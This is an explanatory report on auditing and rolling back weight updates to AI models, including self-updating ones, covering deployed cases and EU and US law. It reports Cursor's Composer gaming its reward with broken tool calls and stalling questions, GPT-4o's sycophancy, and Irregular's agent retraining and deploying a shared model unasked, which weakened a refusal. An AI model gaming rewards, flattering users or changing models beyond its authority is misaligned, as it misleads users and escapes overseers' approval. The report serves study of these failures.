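As a compromise, the same 2024 proposal lets the server see one total for each cluster of users. Larger clusters protect privacy better but make responsibility harder to trace. *EFU* (2025) hides more from the server. Its encryption prevents the server from changing or skipping a removal, or from telling a removal apart from ordinary training. This protects a person who doesn't trust the operator, but it also means that the operator's own log can't show when a removal took place, which an auditor of a rollback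 would want to know.

### Deployed systems and verifiable processing

According to Cao and colleagues, Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. These examples show that training from many small contributions works in practice. The experiments on removing a contributor with FedEraser, FedRecover, Crab and FAUN were all simulations with at most 100 clients, so they don't show that removal works in a deployed product.

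A user of an ordinary federated system also has to trust the company's server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Google design that would replace some of that trust with outside checks. The server's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the program's data secret and lets outsiders verify which program is running. The program's source code is public.

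*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains how a phone can make this check in a system that collects statistics. The operator publishes the program's code and fingerprint in advance. Before the phone sends anything, it compares the published fingerprint with that of the running program and stops if they differ.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes an architecture in which phones encrypt their uploads so that only a ledger service running in protected hardware has the key. This lets a phone limit the server to a fixed list of approved computations. The paper calls its version for large models a prototype.

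Such a ledger serves a different purpose from an update log. Outsiders can use it to check what the operator is allowed to do with the data, but not whether a contribution was sound. If C sends a faulty update to an approved program, every check passes and the model still learns the error.

The technique could still help with self-applied updates. AuditableLLM has to assume that the operator carries out updates as prescribed. If the training program ran in protected hardware, an auditor could verify which published program had produced an update, and would depend less on the operator's word. This would not require making the training notes public.

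### What carries over to a model that trains itself

Liu and Cao and their colleagues found in experiments that a history of updates is valuable, but that bad updates can't be removed just by adding up the rest. The same is true of the retailer's stored updates. Occasional checkpoints and a limited amount of new training correct most of the resulting error.

The retailer has little reason to use FedEraser's shortcut, because exactly replaying the updates to a small adapter takes about a minute. With the shortcut, it would approximate the replay by restoring Tuesday's version, training briefly on Thursday's notes to find the new direction, and applying an update in that direction with the size of Thursday's stored one. Federated recovery saves so much because retraining would require thousands of phones to take part again, whereas the operator of a self-updating model usually has all the training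 text on its own computers. The operator also has to store only one sequence of updates instead of one per client.

Federated learning differs from self-updating in where the data come from. When the server removes C, A's and B's data are still on their phones, and in the experiments C had no influence on those data. (On a real keyboard, the model's suggestions may affect what people type, so C could have some influence.) A self-updating model has no independent contributors. It wrote its Thursday notes after learning from Wednesday's, and FedRecover's formula can't correct the text of the Thursday notes because, like a replay, it holds the data fixed.

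Bad updates are also harder to detect when a model updates itself. A federated server can look for clients whose updates differ from everyone else's, but the retailer can compare Wednesday's update only with the model's own earlier ones. If the model drifts slowly, each update will look much like the last. Federated averaging also dilutes a bad update among many others in the same round, while a self-applied update takes full effect before the next one begins.

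Finally, a federated operator that finds a malicious client can exclude it and, if it knows who controls the client, hold that person responsible. In the retailer's log, the contributor of Wednesday's notes is Tuesday's version of its own model, so there is no outside party to exclude. Responsibility falls on whoever approved the update or set the policy that allowed it.

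## Rollbacks and frequent updates in deployed language models

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a bad ChatGPT update, restore an earlier version and explain what went wrong, as the retailer does with its support model. OpenAI's staff designed, tested and released the update, so it was not self-applied. The case is still useful here because the company published two accounts of it, and because undoing a weight change is much the same whoever made it.

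### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model seeks people's approval instead of giving better answers, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users complained that the model uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports.

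The longer of the two accounts, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching early use and feedback, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
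| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so replacing a model across the whole service took much more work than loading an old checkpoint.

A log also needs a version identifier for every answer, because the date of a complaint isn't enough to identify which weights and system prompt produced the answer. During the release and the rollback, some users had the old weights while others had the new ones. An answer from Sunday afternoon and one from Monday morning could have come from the same weights under different system prompts.

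### How far OpenAI could explain the fault

OpenAI first explained on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin" but was much happier with the May account, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

According to the May account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI combines in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

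User ratings can be a useful training signal at a low weight and still favor flattery at a higher one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

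An approval entry should record such doubts and the reason for overriding them. The account names the company as responsible, but not the person or committee that made the decision.

OpenAI was much less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". To check this properly, it would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, as the retailer could with its groups of notes. Three changes allow eight combinations and ten allow 1,024, and each run would be a substantial training job for ChatGPT. Neither account includes such a comparison.

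OpenAI could still roll back to the earlier model without knowing what had gone wrong with the later one. But a company that doesn't know the cause may repeat the mistake in its next update. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if nobody can measure them precisely. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one.

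Restoring the weights may also have left some effects in place. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Neither account mentions a review of memories saved while the faulty version was in use. Tallam's experiment gives some reason to do one, since restoring the agent's original description did not return it to its initial level of decisiveness, and it remained more decisive than at the start.

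### Cursor's updates every few hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day.

Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on whether people accept those suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

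$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

The training program estimates which direction to change the weights $\theta$ with a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

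Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that action, $R$ is its reward and $J$ is the average reward. The average must be taken over the current version's actions. After an update, the old data no longer quite match the model's behavior, so Cursor sends the new version to users to collect data for the next step. That cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 versions a day if it ran continuously.

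This makes frequent release part of the training method. An operator that tested every version for a day before releasing it would have to train on older data or update far less often.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

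In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
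5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it.

One cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

Composer learns from responses it writes itself, so these updates partly resemble self-applied ones. But the model has much less control than in SEAL, because its rewards depend on users' reactions and on how Cursor's engineers decide to score them.

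### When the reward teaches the wrong behavior

During training, Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without becoming more useful. One involved the tools it uses to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. A failed task earned a negative reward but a discarded one earned nothing, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

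The other problem was harder to recognize. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which are often a good idea. The editing rate would have fallen sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because people want their tasks done and object when they aren't. This is plausible for programming, where users can often see whether code works, but less convincing as a general rule, since OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

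In both cases, Cursor reported that it corrected the reward and kept training. This can be better than a rollback when a behavior has built up over many updates, because there may be no single bad version to remove. But an investigator would then need a record of each change to the reward, with its date and reason. Without one, they would see hundreds of similar training runs in the update log, but not why the model's behavior reversed.

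Neither Cursor post describes an update log, a policy for keeping old checkpoints or a rollback procedure. The posts also don't specify whether a person approves each version or software releases it automatically after the tests. One version every five hours would add up to about 1,750 a year. Cursor may well keep good internal records, but outsiders can't tell from the posts.

Privacy could make some of those records hard to keep. Replaying a Composer update exactly would require the interactions behind it, which may include customers' private code. Records may also be spread across companies, since Cursor trained Composer with the infrastructure company Fireworks (Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*).

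### Anthropic's faults outside the weights

A perfect record of weight updates would not have explained why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to faults in the systems that run its models:

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, at first for 0.8% of requests and for 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic corrected the routing from 4 September |
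| On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September |
| In late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the processor | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Anthropic rolled back the code, model by model, from 4 September |

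If the retailer had a fault like these, the fingerprint of the running weights would still match the log, and returning to Tuesday's weights on the same faulty servers wouldn't fix it. If a weight update had gone out on the same day as the server change, investigators might blame the update. They could check by running the same weights on a server known to work. The record of each answer should therefore also identify the server, its software and settings, and the system prompt.

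Rare faults are easy to miss in tests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, an operator needs to send about 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching one of those servers at least once, because $0.992^{373} \approx 0.05$. Even a request that reaches one may return an answer that looks fine. Anthropic found that its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

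Some users were more likely to get bad answers than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, that user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message during the period. Some users had repeated problems while others had none, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. OpenAI had also gone ahead with its rollback before it was sure of the cause.

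Anthropic also lacked a clear way to link the increase in complaints to each recent change. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect this with a routine change to how requests were distributed, which had sent more traffic to the wrong servers. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. An operator with a complete log may therefore still be unable to investigate unless it has rules for who can read the relevant conversations and when.

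### Irregular's test of a maintenance agent

Staff at OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic knew that they had an update process. Irregular's maintenance agent, by contrast, retrained and replaced the model it shared with the application it maintained, although nobody had planned a weight update. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and initially got none of the test queries right.

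Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, tests, training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new model.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning the model when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to a weight update, though few maintenance agents in businesses may have that much access.

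The updates also had side effects. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen model in a secured environment. The researchers planted six made-up details in the training data, including a fake email address, and the updated model could reproduce three of them. In another test, the model no longer refused something the researchers had trained it to refuse. Both kinds of change would affect every service that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

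Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering work but together lead to changes that nobody separately authorized. In the retailer example, the log might contain a manager's request to fix the application but no approval for a new model. The manager could reasonably say that the request covered only the software. Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may change the model and how people evaluate and approve the result.

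Rollback is more complicated in this setup because the same agent, if the company asks it to find out what went wrong, may already be running on the altered weights. A person, or an agent on a separate and unchanged model, should investigate instead.

Later reports suggest that the technical barriers are low. In November 2026, The Rio Times reported that Fan and colleagues' model could edit its own weights on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It also reported that in Takehi's experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both results came from laboratory experiments, not from incidents in a product.

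### What public case reports leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about failures that users had already noticed, while Cursor's posts are mainly about improvements. If a company reverses a bad update before anyone complains, it may never mention it. These reports therefore can't show how common rollbacks are or how often they fail.

None of the reports describes a way for users to find out which version produced an answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked when people would be able to understand how the model changes from day to day. OpenAI conceded that its release notes had contained too little information about the April update. Better notes would help, but a customer with a complaint needs to know which version was used in a particular conversation.

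The reports also give outsiders little to check, since they contain no fingerprints of the weights and no approval records. OpenAI published neither the test results that supported its release nor the comments of testers who had doubts. Anthropic kept a public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), with entries timed to the minute. An entry on 12 September added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models. Such entries are harder to reshape in hindsight than an explanation written afterward. They record when Anthropic announced its findings but omit the evidence behind them.

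The largest omission concerns the people who received the bad answers. Anthropic gives the share of requests affected by the routing fault, but not what happened to people who relied on the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that the sycophantic model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that many people use ChatGPT for personal advice. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people received such responses or report any attempt to contact them after the rollback.

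## Legal rules for systems that keep learning after release

OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic chose what to publish about their updates, but European Union law will soon limit that choice for some AI systems. The main law is the EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

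Answering questions about refunds is not on that list, so most of these rules don't apply to the retailer's support model. Suppose the retailer also uses a model, bought from a software vendor, that ranks job applicants and updates its own weights every Sunday. This system is high-risk. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the retailer is the deployer because it uses the system.

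### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the rules for classifying systems, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It doesn't cover the articles on conformity assessment and incident reporting, but those duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

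A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification".

A model that trains itself could therefore lose the exemption early. If the vendor starts selling its hiring model in November 2027, the model will probably have no conformity assessment, and so no assessed plan of future changes. The first weekly update after 2 December that affects compliance could then bring the whole system under the new rules.

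### Planned and unplanned changes

A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before release. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
2. It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

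A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Under an exception in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the description to cover the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that keep it compliant. A plan consisting only of "the model will learn from new applications" would hardly be enough, because it sets no bounds on performance.

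Suppose the vendor's plan allows the model to write notes each Sunday from that week's applications for entry-level shop jobs, and to train on them. A new version may go into use only if it agrees with expert reviewers on at least 85% of 1,000 reserved applications, and if the shortlisting rate for women is between 90% and 111% of the rate for men. The Act sets no such numbers, so the vendor has to choose and defend them. Two updates then produce these results:

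| | Week 12 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|
| What the notes teach | Recent applications for the same jobs | The same, but also that career breaks suggest unreliability |
| Agreement with reviewers | 87% | 90% |
| Share of women shortlisted | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of men shortlisted | 30% | 30% |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Week 12's update is within the plan, so it needs no new assessment. Week 13's is outside it, even though the model's outputs match the reviewers' judgments more often than before. If that version is deployed because of a faulty test, the vendor has very probably made a substantial modification, because the change was outside the plan and affects compliance with the Act's requirements on bias. If the test works and rejects the version, the system in use hasn't changed.

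An unplanned change isn't automatically substantial. An update that only shortens explanations, for example, might not affect the model's compliance or purpose. The vendor should also include rollback in the plan, listing the versions it may restore and the tests it will run afterward. This settles before an emergency whether restoring an old version is itself an unplanned change.

### How much freedom the plan gives the vendor

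The exception gives providers a reason to write a broad plan. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from the Brussels research center CERRE, points out that providers have a strategic choice about how much future change to include in the first assessment. For most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, Article 43 lets the provider carry out that assessment without an outside body. The provider could therefore write and approve a permissive plan, and an authority might not look at it until something went wrong.

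Even a sensible plan can miss gradual drift if it compares each update only with the previous version, not with the one originally assessed. CERRE suggests that authorities could also require a periodic check of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, although it warns about the cost to companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that includes CERRE's paper, but they are not responsible for its conclusions. All three would benefit from light rules on routine updates.

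A planned change to one system can also put another outside its tested conditions. In CERRE's example, one hospital AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the alarm level for patients on the ward. When the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the unchanged ward system receives scores on a different scale from those used to validate it. The ward system may then raise the alarm too late, even though neither provider has made a substantial modification.

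The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidance from May covers only classification. CERRE therefore looks to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules. Roughly, the Blue Guide treats a change as substantial if the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk beyond what the original risk assessment covered, and requires new protective measures.

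Under the Blue Guide, a new assessment need not repeat tests of aspects that the change did not affect. The vendor would first have to show which aspects a weight update left unaffected, because Usama and Qadir found that ordinary updates often changed decisions outside their declared scope.

### Feedback loops in hiring

Article 15(4) applies directly to models that learn from their own outputs. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

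The hiring model could easily create a feedback loop. Applicants it ranks low never get the job, so it gets no data on how well they would have done. If it learns from the people the retailer hired, its training data will include plenty of good employees without career breaks and almost none with them, which will seem to confirm week 13's mistake. When the model also writes the training notes, it can repeat the mistake there.

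The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy. The retailer could have staff interview a random 5% of applicants regardless of rank, which would give the vendor some evidence about people the model would have rejected. The vendor could also have a frozen earlier version of the model write the notes. Both measures should go into the plan, so that an authority can check whether the vendor followed it.

### Event logs are not update logs

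The Act requires several kinds of record, and the one it calls a log is mainly about the system in operation:

| Record | Main contents | How long the provider must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Events that the system records automatically | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Design, training methods, data sources, planned changes, tests, and relevant changes over the system's life | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
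| Quality management documents (Articles 17 and 18) | Procedures for managing modifications, and the responsibilities of managers and staff | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

An event log might show that the system ranked an applicant 212th on Tuesday at 10:14. It need not contain the notes from Sunday's training, the random seeds, the parent version or the name of the person who approved the update. Article 12 does require logging that helps identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A cautious vendor could read this as a reason to log every weight change, but the article requires far less than the full record described earlier in the design of a tamper-evident log.

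Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones. It must also include test reports, including those on planned changes, dated and signed by the people responsible. These signatures are the closest the Act comes to requiring a named approver for an update, but it is unclear whether someone has to sign the results every Sunday or only the tests that supported the original plan.

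The retention periods also work poorly for models that are updated often. A model that changes weekly goes through 26 versions in six months, and an applicant may complain only after the event logs for her version are gone. On a literal reading, the ten-year period for keeping documentation starts at the system's release, not at each update. If the vendor released the system in January 2028 and updated it within the plan in December 2037, it could discard the documentation of that update a month later.

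### Who becomes responsible for a modified system

A provider under the Act is a person, company, public authority or other body, so a model can't be one, no matter how much of its own training it does. If the model updates itself as the vendor designed it to, the vendor remains responsible.

A customer that changes a system can become responsible for it. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer's HR department takes a system assessed for ranking outside applicants and uses it to judge current employees for promotion. It feeds the system performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never tested as inputs, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. These changes would likely count as a substantial modification. If so, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

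The Omnibus made the vendor's remaining duties more specific. The vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. But CERRE found no clear duty for the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification. The vendor might keep sending weekly updates to a system the retailer had altered, and neither would have tested the combination.

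Article 25 is harder to apply if a maintenance agent retrains the hiring model without being told to, as Irregular's agent did with its application's model. CERRE identifies a similar gap where an agent starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. The retailer seems the natural party to hold responsible, because it gave the agent access to the weights, but it could argue that it never "made" the modification. Guidelines could close this gap by stating that changes made by an organization's agents count as made by the organization.

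### Corrective action and hasty rollback

If the vendor has reason to think that week 13's version breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the retailer. Restoring week 12's version could be a suitable correction.

The episode may also be a serious incident. The definition, repeated in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting, covers certain harms that a system causes directly or indirectly, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in hiring can be such a breach. *Article 73* (European Commission, official consolidated text) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider or deployer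 becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths, widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. A rollback that overwrites the only copy of week 13's weights could be such an alteration.

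The rule is narrower than it may appear. It requires notice, not permission, and it applies to investigations that follow a report. The vendor could argue that a rollback made to protect applicants isn't an investigation at all. But it can satisfy both articles without relying on that argument:

1. The retailer stops using the rankings and has staff review applications. This protects applicants without changing the weights.
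2. The vendor copies the running weights, server settings, any stored memory and the relevant logs, and records their fingerprints.
3. The vendor tells the authority which version it intends to restore.
4. It restores and tests that version, and keeps the copies of the faulty one.

Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can also order companies to retain data and documents for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model behind them. Such an order could stop routine deletion during an inquiry, but it can't bring back a checkpoint the company has already deleted.

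### General-purpose models and the one-third criterion

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation of training and testing up to date. Developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. These rules don't include the high-risk regime's substantial modification test. CERRE explains that a general-purpose system usually has no conformity assessment for a specific purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare the system with.

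The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models deal with companies that modify someone else's model. The modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the guidelines use computing power:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

Here $C$ is the total computation used in training. If the modifier can't find out the original amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for another general-purpose model. The modifier's duties cover only the modification. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its life.

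Small self-applied updates will almost never meet this criterion. Suppose the original model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and each update trains all its weights on 750,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so even if all the updates are counted together, it would take about 4.4 million of them to reach a third of the original compute. At 200 updates a day, that would take 61 years.

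The computing power used for an update is also a poor measure of how much the update matters. Glass and colleagues' edit removed most refusals of harmful requests without any further training. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has studied a more relevant measure, the change in a model's behavior after modification. It presents this measure as one possible part of a broader assessment of whether a modified model is a new one.

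### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar idea to the EU's planned changes, but it reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, authorization of the plan lets the manufacturer make the listed changes later without a new application. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for three parts:

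- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria that each change must meet.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that staff make. The manufacturer has to state which kind it proposes, and whether every device will receive the same update or devices at different hospitals may diverge. A self-updating device is therefore possible in principle, but open-ended learning is hard to fit within the guidance because the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

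Suppose a plan allows a model that detects lung nodules to retrain on images from a new type of scanner, provided it still finds at least 94% of nodules in a fixed test set. The manufacturer can release an update that meets this requirement under the plan. If the manufacturer also wants the model to detect broken ribs, it has to check whether the change needs a new submission, because new medical uses normally do. Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies have to implement the changes exactly as planned.

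The FDA's approach protects better against a self-serving plan than the EU's rules for hiring systems do, because an outside regulator judges the limits in advance. But the manufacturer must know what it wants to change before applying, and it can describe much less if the model itself chooses what to learn next.

### Liability for harm after an update

The AI Act mainly regulates companies' conduct, while the new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines when they have to compensate people for harm. It covers software, including AI, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction to the original text means the directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

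Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses updates its own weights every week. One update makes it recommend too much, and a user ends up in the hospital. A court deciding whether the app was defective has to consider the effect of the app's ability to keep learning after release. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes.

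Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They can't use that defense if the defect comes from software, including an update, or from a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer has control over changes it makes or authorizes, and also when it can supply updates itself or through someone else. A developer that runs the self-updating process would find it hard to claim that the app had left its control. If another company substantially modifies the app outside the developer's control and supplies it to users, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer.

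Under a recital, a product substantially modified by continued learning counts as newly made available when the modification happens. An app first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update substantially modified it in 2027, and the usual ten-year limit for claims could start again.

The injured user would have little chance of finding the faulty update alone, and the directive makes this easier in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

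- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage

A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

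These rules encourage a manufacturer to keep good records, because an update log and saved checkpoints may be its best means of disproving a presumption. They also discourage it from creating records that could prove the claimant right. A manufacturer can't disclose a log it never made, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. A recital partly closes this gap by treating the lack of legally required means of logging a product's operation as a breach of safety rules. But this again concerns only logs of operation, so a manufacturer could comply while keeping almost no record of training.

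The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and the loss of non-professional data. A job applicant rejected because of discrimination has to use other laws, as does the customer who never received the promised refund.

EU countries must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. So for a time, the same faulty update could lead to different claims in different countries.

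### Keeping training records and erasing personal data

A complete update log for the hiring model would contain real people's applications, or notes based on them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for using it.

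The Omnibus leaves these rights largely intact. It allows more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. But it keeps the original Act's condition that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After the data is deleted, the vendor could still have the result of a bias test, but an investigator might be unable to repeat the test.

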